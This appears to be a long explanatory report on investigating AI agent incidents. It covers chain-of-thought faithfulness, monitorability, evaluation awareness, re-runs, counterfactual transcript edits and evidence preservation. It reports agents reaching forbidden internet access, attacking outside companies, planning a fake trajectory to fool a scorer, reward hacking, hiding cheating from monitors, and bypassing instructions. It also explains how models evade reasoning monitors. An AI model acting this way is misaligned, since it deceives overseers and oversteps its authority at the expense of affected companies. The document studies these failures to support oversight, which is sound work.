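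Records of an attack can themselves be dangerous. The July logs and messages contained working passwords and private data, and SC Media's writers ended up with largely intact copies of stolen files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company analysed the attackers' actions on its own machines, partly because commercial AI services had blocked its requests. This had the benefit of keeping stolen credentials on its systems. Write-once storage makes the privacy problem worse, because nobody can remove personal data recorded by mistake until the retention period ends. Some cloud providers also encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it, which protects customers from the provider but rules out ordinary introspection.

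The deeper the recording point, the more data there is to store. If each of 1,200 agents had a virtual machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, saving all of it once a minute would produce 9.6 terabytes a minute, so a practical monitor has to record selected events and will miss others. Even the message board was hard to handle. The part of the store that agents used for it held about 20 million files and folders, but only 1.2 million of them belonged to the agents' messages and files. Most of the messages' total size came from fragments of files that agents had split up to post.

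Even records that the agents cannot reach can do no good for weeks if nobody acts on them. Around 26 May, six weeks before the attack, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 5 July responders found evidence that someone had taken over the software store, but the leaders of incident response did not understand why the message board mattered. Hugging Face had a smaller version of this problem when the break-in spread over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

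Splitting the evidence between organisations adds a further delay. When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, each company held half of what it needed to identify the attackers. The agents gained their widest control over OpenAI's systems on 19 July, and the companies did not compare their evidence until 20 July. If Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's software store by 17 July, mentioning it in reply might have stopped the agents two days before they gained that control.

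## Is a model's written reasoning reliable evidence?

Logs and third-party records can show that an agent deleted a customer table, but they rarely show why. An agent can run the same command whether it misread its instructions or knowingly ignored them. Of the records made at the time, often only the chain of thought distinguishes the two cases. Wijk and colleagues relied on chains of thought for much of what they reported about the July agents' motives.

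Some questions are almost impossible to answer without a model's written reasoning. OpenAI points out that if a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its actions alone can't show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose, but its reasoning might.

### Omission, rationalisation and deceit

Suppose the agent that deleted the customer table wrote beforehand, "The disk is nearly full, so I will remove the old table." This statement could fail to explain the deletion in several ways.

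The agent may have left the real cause of its decision out of its reasoning. Perhaps the cause was a note in one of the project's files with an instruction to delete the table.

The agent may instead have decided on deletion before it wrote anything, and then produced a reason that fitted. Researchers call this post-hoc rationalisation, and it doesn't require any intention to mislead.

The agent may also have mentioned the disk so that a reader would accept the deletion. This would be strategic deception, which, unlike omission and rationalisation, requires the agent to have a reader in mind.

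*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews tests for unfaithful reasoning. Researchers can plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. They can alter the reasoning and check whether the model's performance drops, as it should if the model was relying on the text. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If performance then drops, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss. No single test catches every fault, and investigators cannot apply any of them to a transcript alone, because they all require running the model again.

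### Planted hints

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test using hints, described in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave a model a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. The researchers checked whether the model disclosed this influence in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

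In most cases, then, someone reading the reasoning would have found an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint that had caused it. The test doesn't show whether the model rationalised or left the hint out to mislead anyone.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a larger test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A misleading hint had influenced the answer in 10,506 cases.

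| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in its reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both its reasoning and its answer | about 32% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

The reasoning acknowledged the hint in nearly 88 per cent of cases, far more often than in Anthropic's experiment. But the two experiments tested different models, and acknowledging a hint may be a less demanding test than admitting that the hint decided the answer. The comparison within the study is more useful. Models acknowledged the hint much more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so an investigator who receives only the final answers misses most of the admissions.

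*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. It examined cases where a model reached its answer through a plainly illogical step and did not admit it. To find out whether the models knew these steps were illogical, the researchers had each model check its own reasoning in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its ordinary mode, flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its confirmed cases, while the weaker Qwen 72B did so in 3 of 10. The researchers suggest that the strongest models are aware of their errors.

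That conclusion seems too strong. Claude also flagged 40 of the 56 other questions in its set, where the researchers had not confirmed an illogical shortcut, so it may flag reasoning too readily. Also, a model that can find an error on rereading may not have known about it when writing.

### Do hard tasks force a model to show its working?

The main case for relying on chains of thought is that models sometimes need them. A model can do only so much computation before it writes the next word, so on a task that needs more, it has to write out intermediate steps, which people can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose many authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes this argument and calls the opportunity to monitor models this way "new and fragile".

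*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Scott Emmons and colleagues, uses the same idea to explain the hint results. A model can answer many hinted questions without writing out any reasoning, so the reasoning it does write may be an afterthought. When Emmons and colleagues made the task hard enough to require written reasoning, monitors caught almost everything. If they are right, investigators can trust the reasoning behind a days-long hacking campaign more than that behind a single quick deletion.

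Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a gap in this argument. A model may need to write out steps to reach its answer, but not to account for a particular influence on that answer. For example, a model diagnosing a patient may need several written steps to convert the laboratory results, but factor in the patient's age without writing anything about it.

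They tested this on difficult diagnoses. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the answer without it. They then ran the model many times with a fact about the patient and many times without it, and calculated:

minimum share of correct answers influenced by the fact = (success rate with it − success rate without it) / success rate with it

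Suppose a model answers correctly in 50 of 100 runs when it knows the patient's sex, and in 40 of 100 when it doesn't. At least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20 per cent, depended on that fact. If its written reasoning is faithful, the model should mention the influence of the patient's sex in at least 20 per cent of the correct answers. If it does so in only 2 per cent, it discloses the influence a tenth as often as it should.

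In the real experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers that required reasoning, and another clinical fact influenced at least 24 per cent. The model's written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Rationalisation can't explain this, because the model could not have reached the answer before it started writing.

Bürger and colleagues tested fairly small models on harmless tasks, so the rates may not carry over to a large model planning an attack. They expect reasoning to become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the thing the reader wants to know about, but this is still a hypothesis. Their method also gives a rate across many runs and can't show whether the fact influenced any particular run. An investigator with a single transcript can learn from the study that omissions are common, but not whether that transcript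 contains one.

### Measuring monitorability

Investigators often need a model's written reasoning only to detect a particular kind of behaviour, so it doesn't have to report every influence on the model. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of tests for this kind of detection in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's actions.

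In each test, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about it. The question might be whether a planted hint changed the answer, which theorem the model used in a proof, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The researchers can check the monitor's answers against known results. The score depends on both kinds of error:

score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

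The score multiplies the share of real cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. Monitors generally score better when models write more, and much better with access to the reasoning than with the actions alone.

Guan and colleagues followed two of OpenAI's training runs and concluded that the training had not made the models materially harder to monitor overall. But on some tasks that did not strictly require reasoning, the models wrote less reasoning as training went on and became harder to monitor.

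### How training can teach a model to keep quiet

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), an earlier OpenAI study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, showed how training could make this evidence unreliable. A monitor read the reasoning of a model learning to solve programming tasks and reliably caught reward hacking, because the model wrote openly about what it was doing. When the researchers then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning, the model learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

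A chain of thought that contains nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a model did nothing wrong if the developer penalised suspicious ones in training. An investigator needs to know how the developer trained the model before interpreting the absence of suspicious reasoning.

OpenAI hides the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model's work in training, so that a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. This removes the most direct pressure but not all of it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other concerns. Reasoning can leak into the grading by accident, and because the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, what it learns about one may affect the other. The paper adds another cause, a reward that fails to capture what the developer wanted.

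### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI attributes most of the drop to Astra writing less reasoning. Astra produced more short or empty chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, and on several tests the difference between the models largely disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length.

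On two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. The planted change shifted its answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently of the change, much as in the hint experiments. On a programming test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as routine code cleanup, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

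Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from hard tasks, because fewer kinds of misbehaviour are now hard enough to require written reasoning.

OpenAI separately measured controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning as instructed. Each test pairs a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Davies and Bearman consider this ability a likely prerequisite for deliberate deception, though a model that has it won't necessarily use it to deceive.

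There are some early signs that a model's written reasoning can change when it is monitored. In one test, Astra wrote disproportionately little once it learned that a monitor would read its reasoning, and it sometimes escaped detection as a result. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. In sabotage tests, a monitor designed to detect sabotage almost always caught Astra when it could read Astra's actions as well as its reasoning.

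OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. That caveat is fair for evasion, but OpenAI also measured a fall in monitorability without asking Astra to hide anything. Investigators probably have more reason to worry about that fall than about evasion, since an agent in a real incident could leave them little written reasoning to read without trying to conceal anything.

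OpenAI hasn't established what caused the extra controllability. It is "fairly confident" that training put no significant direct grading pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes in the model's design aren't the cause. Unlike in earlier models, controllability rose markedly during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, alongside the model's growing ability to work without written reasoning. If OpenAI is right, hiding the reasoning from graders was not enough to preserve it as evidence.

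Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which let a model do more of its reasoning internally before it writes. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

Other companies report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning remains legible and no more controllable than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Anthropic found a slight increase in controllability in Claude Mythos 5.1 with the most effective prompt, but in its audits, it found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank their models from these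 figures.

### Why the July agents left their reasoning alone

The July agents that wanted to falsify the record of their actions did not alter their reasoning, although it was in the same transcripts. In its chain of thought, one agent wrote about preparing a "sanitized fake trajectory" for the scorer, so anyone who read the reasoning would have discovered the plan. Another asked itself, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

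Wijk and colleagues offer some tentative explanations. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and the agents may have known this. Training may have left them in the habit of ignoring whether a scorer reads their reasoning. Or they may have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper, or from general knowledge of how such scorers work.

It matters which explanation is right because a habit might survive an agent's discovery that someone reads its reasoning, but a belief that nobody reads it would not. Published reports now describe how investigators used the July agents' reasoning against them, and a future agent could read those reports just as the July agents read the ExploitGym paper.

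The July agents may also have been candid partly because they lacked the ability to control their reasoning. Sol could rarely control even a thousand tokens of reasoning, and longer reasoning is harder to control. However, most of the July agents were copies of HPIM, whose abilities may have been different. Astra's scores suggest that investigators can't count on newer models to be as candid.

### Why an admission usually outweighs an excuse

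Courts have long treated a statement that damages the speaker as more credible than one that helps the speaker. The same rule works for chains of thought, for a reason that a little arithmetic makes clear. The weight of any piece of text depends on how much more often guilty agents write it than innocent ones:

weight = chance of the text if the violation was deliberate / chance of the text if it was a mistake

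In an invented example, 100 agents knowingly break a rule and 100 break it by mistake. In the first group, 40 write that they are breaking the rule, and in the second, 1 writes something that looks like such an admission. An admission is therefore 40 times as likely after a deliberate violation as after a mistake. If an investigator initially considered the two equally likely, an admission would raise the probability of a deliberate violation from 50 to about 98 per cent. A transcript without an admission is about 0.6 times as likely after a deliberate violation as after a mistake (60/99), so it would lower the probability only to about 38 per cent.

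Now suppose the model is less monitorable, and only 5 of the 100 guilty agents write an admission. An admission still raises the probability of guilt to about 83 per cent, but the absence of one barely lowers it, to 49 per cent. As models become less monitorable, the absence of an admission loses its value as evidence before an admission does.

An innocent explanation in a model's written reasoning is usually weak evidence, because an agent that made a mistake would write one, but so would an agent that rationalised or lied. The explanation becomes useful when it contains something investigators can check. For example, if the agent wrote that the disk was nearly full, a storage log from another machine can confirm or refute that, and the log then provides most of the evidence.

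An admission in a model's written reasoning can clarify what its actions leave ambiguous. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, as summarised by OpenAI, Astra often asked the user for permission before going beyond its assignment. Sometimes it received only automated messages and went ahead anyway. Its actions alone could look like an honest misunderstanding about consent, but in some runs Astra had recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated, which makes a misunderstanding hard to believe. Astra also often suspected that the exercises were simulated, so the admission is better evidence of what it knew than of how it would behave elsewhere.

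### Role-play, passing thoughts and garbled text

The rule depends on innocent agents rarely writing false admissions. If 10 of the 100 innocent agents in the example did so, the weight of an admission would fall from 40 to 4.

A model's written reasoning could contain a false admission because the model is role-playing. In one controllability test, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, and it still answered correctly. A model that can do this on request could presumably write a villain's confession too. Before relying on an admission, investigators should check whether the prompt or a message from another agent asked for one or set up a fictional scene. If so, the admission may show only that the model followed instructions.

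Agents also write down plans that they never carry out. One July agent, 49903, considered interfering with its own task's grading. It put the risk of sabotaging its own run at more than 10 per cent and dropped the idea because the possible gain was too small. The first half of that reasoning, quoted alone, would read like a confession. Showing that an agent carried out a written plan requires evidence of a matching action, preferably from a record that the agent could not edit.

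A model's reasoning can be sincere and still be wrong about the facts. PHASEONE10841, which started the July agents' main message board, wrote that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It apparently did not realise how much its own posts had inspired them. Its reasoning is good evidence of what it believed, but not of how the board began.

Garbled reasoning causes a different problem, because readers may disagree about what the model admitted. Wijk and colleagues marked passages whose meaning they could not work out. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal. It then wrote in its reasoning that nobody had vetoed the proposal and that it would proceed, but the investigators could not tell what it meant to proceed with. The passage is evidence that the agent went ahead without real agreement, but it can't support a more specific charge.

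Developers sometimes translate a model's written reasoning into plainer language. Davies and Bearman mention that an OpenAI report on another incident printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning. An admission that appears only in the translation is partly the translator's opinion. Investigators should therefore keep the original and have several people interpret it separately, without telling them what the agent may have done. If the readers disagree, the passage shouldn't count as an admission or as evidence in the agent's favour.

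## Can the failure be reproduced if the model recognises a test?

When a transcript doesn't show what caused a failure, investigators can run the model again to see whether the failure recurs. This only helps if the model behaves in the re-run as it did in the original case. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product that behaved differently during testing.

In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014, in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars had passed in the laboratory. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and it carried out a recall that did not fix them. In September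 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency stated in a notice of violation that the engine software used the steering, speed and other inputs to recognise the official test cycle, and ran the full emission controls only during the test.

The cars would have passed the laboratory test every time it was repeated. The road measurements revealed the failure because the software did not treat ordinary driving as a test.

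Language models can also behave differently during tests, but usually nobody has programmed them to. Volkswagen's engineers wrote a rule that other engineers could look for in the code. A model may instead learn during training to tell tests from ordinary use, which leaves no separate rule to find.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing or examining it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions an early example from 2024, in which Claude 3 Opus reasoned, unprompted, that its information-retrieval task might be a test.

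Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen transcript from a test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen one from real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of humans scored 0.92. The models in the study are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

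Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself make it suspect a test, so researchers also count how often models mention being tested unprompted. In their September 2025 study of training against deception, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the share of samples in which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. A year later, Apollo found a share of 50.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but it used different tests, so the three figures do not form a single trend.

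Counting mentions misses any recognition that the model does not write down, so *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six open-weight models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In every model, the best probe scored above 0.7 on the same scale, which runs from guessing to perfect recognition. The models' internal activity therefore differs between tests and ordinary use, but this doesn't show that the models act on the difference.

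Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave models simulated research jobs at an AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. They counted how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test, and also questioned the models. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning, so the zero is weak evidence that it did not suspect one.

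Souly and colleagues also investigated what makes a test recognisable. They took logs of real programming work at the UK AI Security Institute and had models carry out the same tasks in their simulation. When they showed a model one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test, the best model was right 62 per cent of the time and most did worse than guessing. The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, and in their reasoning they often cited the task's high stakes and sensitive subject.

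An investigator needs to know what kind of clue made the model suspect a test. An unconvincing tool output exists only in the re-run, so it can make the re-run misleading. If the task itself looks like a test, the model probably suspected one during the original run too, so comparing the two runs may still be fair. The July agents, for instance, knew from the start that they were doing a benchmark, so a re-run that looked like a benchmark would match the original in that respect.

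### Recognition can change behaviour in either direction

A model can recognise a test and carry on as before. Souly and colleagues found that models often mentioned that they might be in a test, did the task anyway, and later reasoned confidently as though the situation were real. To find out whether recognising a test changes behaviour, researchers have to suppress or strengthen that recognition while keeping the task the same.

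When Apollo and OpenAI altered the model's written reasoning to remove awareness of a test, covert actions became more common. Adding that awareness made them less common. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes a more direct method, in which researchers weakened the patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, and some of these adjustments increased misbehaviour. Changing a model's internal activity may have other effects too, but both experiments suggest that some good behaviour in tests depends on recognising the test.

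An incident at Anthropic suggests the opposite. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated.

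Anthropic then built simulated exercises that reproduced features of this incident and others, and ran them 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every severely harmful run, the model had concluded that the situation was at least partly fake. In 76 per cent of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people or companies it met were bots or actors.

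The model was right that these re-runs were simulated, so the results cannot show how often Mythos 5 would do the same if it correctly concluded that a situation was real. Anthropic also warns that the program running the exercises was trying to draw out misbehaviour, which probably inflated the rates. The finding that Mythos 5 did worse than its successors is more reliable than the percentages.

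*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an online essay about investigating the motives behind bad actions, reports that Gemini models sometimes recognised which misbehaviour a test was designed to detect and deliberately produced it. Volkswagen's software made its cars look better under test, but a model that recognises a test might look better or worse, so a bad result in a re-run also needs checking.

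### How many re-runs are enough?

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real runs. Investigators re-run it, but it recognises 80 per cent of the re-runs as tests and behaves well in all of those. Only the remaining 20 per cent can show the fault, so it appears in 0.20 × 0.05 = 1 per cent of re-runs. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all is

chance of seeing nothing = (1 − share not recognised × real rate)^(number of re-runs)

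With 100 re-runs, the chance of a clean result is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the model never recognised a test, it would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against the fault in the second case but weak evidence in the first.

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, investigators would need 59 re-runs if the model recognised none of them as tests and 299 if it recognised 80 per cent, while no number would be enough if it recognised them all.

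Investigators might try discarding every re-run in which the model mentions a test. If this worked perfectly and left only the 20 unrecognised runs, the chance of not seeing the failure in any of them would be 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, almost the same as before. Discarding runs shows that the hundred re-runs provided only about as much evidence as twenty, but it adds no evidence. The model may also recognise tests without mentioning them, so the true number could be smaller than twenty.

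If a fault does not recur in 100 re-runs, its rate in re-runs could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the model recognised 80 per cent of the re-runs as tests, the rate in real use could be as high as 15 per cent. A report of 100 clean re-runs is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how often the model recognised the test.

### What a re-run needs

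Investigators first need the exact weights, because a later version of the model may behave differently. Anthropic showed this by giving several models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of samples, while Opus 5 held back in all of them. A re-run with Opus 5 alone would have suggested that the incident was very unlikely. But Opus 5 almost never held back on a transcript from another incident, so investigators can't correct for using the newer model by assuming that it is always more careful.

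They also need every instruction and message the model received, and the same versions of its tools. The environment has to start in the same state, with the same files, accounts and permissions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the saved message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum. Even those may not be enough if the model used live services, because the services change and nobody should attack them a second time. The essay suggests having another language model imitate the services' replies.

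In these exercises a language model writes the simulated people's messages, so the model being tested may again recognise the test. Anthropic notes that messages that read as if a language model wrote them can give the simulation away.

The July incident would be particularly hard to restage. Investigators would need a software store with the same flaws, around 1,200 agents joining at different times, and a substitute for Hugging Face. Anthropic tried a much simpler version in which the model found notes from other agents and could follow a short chain of deliberately easy exploits to a simulated Hugging Face. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to reward hack did so in 38 per cent of runs.

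That result supports the idea that training models in ways that encourage reward hacking makes such attacks more likely. It is weaker evidence about HPIM, the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the July agents, because Anthropic tested different models. The zeros for ordinary models are also hard to interpret, since the exercise was much simpler and those models may have behaved better because they recognised what it was about.

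Even an exact copy of the original conditions would not always produce the same actions. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so one different word early in a run can lead to a different plan hours later. Reproducing a failure therefore means measuring how often it happens under the same conditions. A single re-run without the failure does not show that the original transcript was false.

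### Restarting the original run and changing one thing

Investigators can avoid restaging a whole incident if they still have the transcript. They give the model the transcript up to a chosen point, let it continue from there, and do this many times. Then they change one detail, repeat the runs, and compare the results. The comparison can show whether the detail affected what the model did, which the original transcript can't because it records only one version of events.

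Anthropic used this method to test its first explanation of the Mythos 5 incident. In July it had said that its models attacked real targets apparently because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a point shortly before it committed to publishing the package, and they added technical evidence that it had reached the real internet. The share of samples in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went on to act outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent.

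The model's stated belief therefore seems to have mattered less than Anthropic first thought, but it still had some effect. When researchers added an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said.

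In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. Opus 4.7 had written that the company was real, so researchers tested whether its actions depended on having permission. They changed one piece of evidence at a time and counted how often the model interacted with the company's systems at all, even by reading public pages.

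| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model acted on the company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | about 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | about 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference to the model's behaviour, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. This suggests that developers could help prevent such attacks by clearly stating the limits of an exercise. It also makes the attack look more like recklessly assuming permission than knowingly defying a prohibition. Even so, the model attacked a company it had recognised as real without checking whether it was allowed to.

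Restarting a model from a point in a transcript can show that its good behaviour there was lucky. An internal Anthropic research model broke into several outside systems, then recognised a real company and stopped. When researchers restarted it from that moment and let it take up to ten further actions, it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of runs. Anthropic notes that the model might still have stopped eventually if it had a separate small chance of stopping at each step. But the original transcript alone would make the model look much more cautious than it was.

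The point from which investigators restart a transcript also affects the result. Anthropic inserted a reminder telling Mythos 5 to leave alone any system its task did not name. When the reminder came immediately before the restart, the model stopped in 90 per cent of runs. When three turns of its earlier activity came between the reminder and the restart, it stopped in only 40 per cent. A model that has already started misbehaving tends to continue, so restarting late in the transcript can make the model seem more willing to begin than it was. Investigators can reduce this problem by restarting from several points, including one before the first harmful step.

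Researchers can also use such changes to test a suspected motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, had to add an automatic check to a software library. The check failed because the library already contained many errors. In 13 per cent of runs, the model got its change through without fixing them all, contrary to its instructions. If the model was avoiding work, it should do this less often when there were fewer errors to fix. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the rate fell smoothly.

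They then checked whether the model would hide its shortcut by choosing a narrower review that would miss it. The model never chose the narrower review more often after cheating than after honest work. The essay treats this as weak evidence against a cover-up, because the model may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice. The evidence for laziness is stronger because it depends on a predicted change in behaviour rather than the absence of one.

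Edited transcripts are still artificial, because an inserted message may look out of place and another model has to simulate the replies to any new commands. Anthropic also used language models to grade the results. It trusts comparisons between two conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is slightly too strict will usually be too strict in both.

### METR's proposal and the locked model

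Outsiders cannot do any of this without access to the model. METR published a proposal on 28 July 2026, according to its *Updates*, for how independent researchers could investigate an AI system's propensities after an incident. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity, not what it is able to do.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions METR wants answered. Some concern the incident itself, such as which models took part, how their reasoning developed and whether they deceived anyone. Others are whether the agent would have done something worse in different circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause.

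METR says researchers investigating a failure should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They should also have complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also sees a place for narrower inquiries that establish basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder.

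The next day, OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed terms for the July inquiry that left out several of the questions that most need re-runs. Wijk and colleagues say the omitted questions included whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances and how the behaviour arose in training. They could not have answered the first by experiment anyway, because they had no access to HPIM. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

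This left some of the investigators' explanations untested. Wijk and colleagues concluded that impossible exercises had driven agents to search widely for ways to cheat. That is plausible from the transcripts, but the direct test would be to give HPIM similar exercises that it could solve and see whether it still looked for other agents' notes.

OpenAI had a good reason to restrict access to a model that had just attacked another company. Encryption presumably keeps the weights intact, which is much better for a later inquiry than deleting them. The evidence probably still exists, but OpenAI decides whether anyone will examine it. OpenAI could perhaps have kept HPIM away from ordinary research while staff ran selected restarts for the investigators on isolated machines.

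### A duty to preserve

Aviation law does not leave that decision to the airline. Under US rules, an operator must preserve the wreckage and the recordings as far as possible until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody. Until then, people may disturb the wreckage only to rescue someone, prevent further damage to it or protect the public. Before moving it, they should record its position with photographs, sketches and notes where possible. The operator must also keep its internal documents about the accident until the board allows it to discard them.

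The nearest equivalent in the EU's AI Act is Article 73(6), which covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The provider must investigate without delay and cooperate with the authorities. It must inform them before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

This is weaker than the aviation rule because the provider has to inform the authorities but does not need their permission. The paragraph also doesn't explicitly require the provider to keep the other things a re-run needs, such as the prompts, tool versions and state of the environment. A provider could therefore preserve the weights and still leave investigators unable to recreate what happened.

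Article 73 seems to have applied formally since 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that define high-risk systems were postponed to December 2027, so the article should have little practical effect until then. Article 73 also covers systems placed on the EU market, and HPIM was an unreleased research model, so Article 73(6) would probably not have governed what OpenAI did with it even if those rules had already applied.

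## Can the cause be read from the model's internals?

OpenAI locked HPIM away after the July attack but presumably still has its weights. Stored weights are the closest thing to wreckage that an AI failure leaves. If someone hashed the file before the incident and kept the hash elsewhere, investigators can hash the file again to check whether the weights have changed. They can also examine the weights without questioning the model, so it can't adapt its answers to the inquiry.

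Investigators of SilkAir 185 could learn from a jackscrew at 2.5 units because engineers had designed the part and knew what each position did. Training adjusts a language model's billions of weights together, without anyone designing them individually. The weights that produce a disastrous command also produce ordinary useful work, so there may be no broken part to find.

Running a model does not change its weights, so investigators who want to know why an agent deleted a customer table need the transcript as well as the weights. When they feed the transcript through the stored weights, the model repeats the calculations of the original run, apart from small rounding differences, without generating new text, and they can record the intermediate results. This works only if the transcript contains everything the model read, including any developer instructions that users never saw.

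### Activations, probes and features

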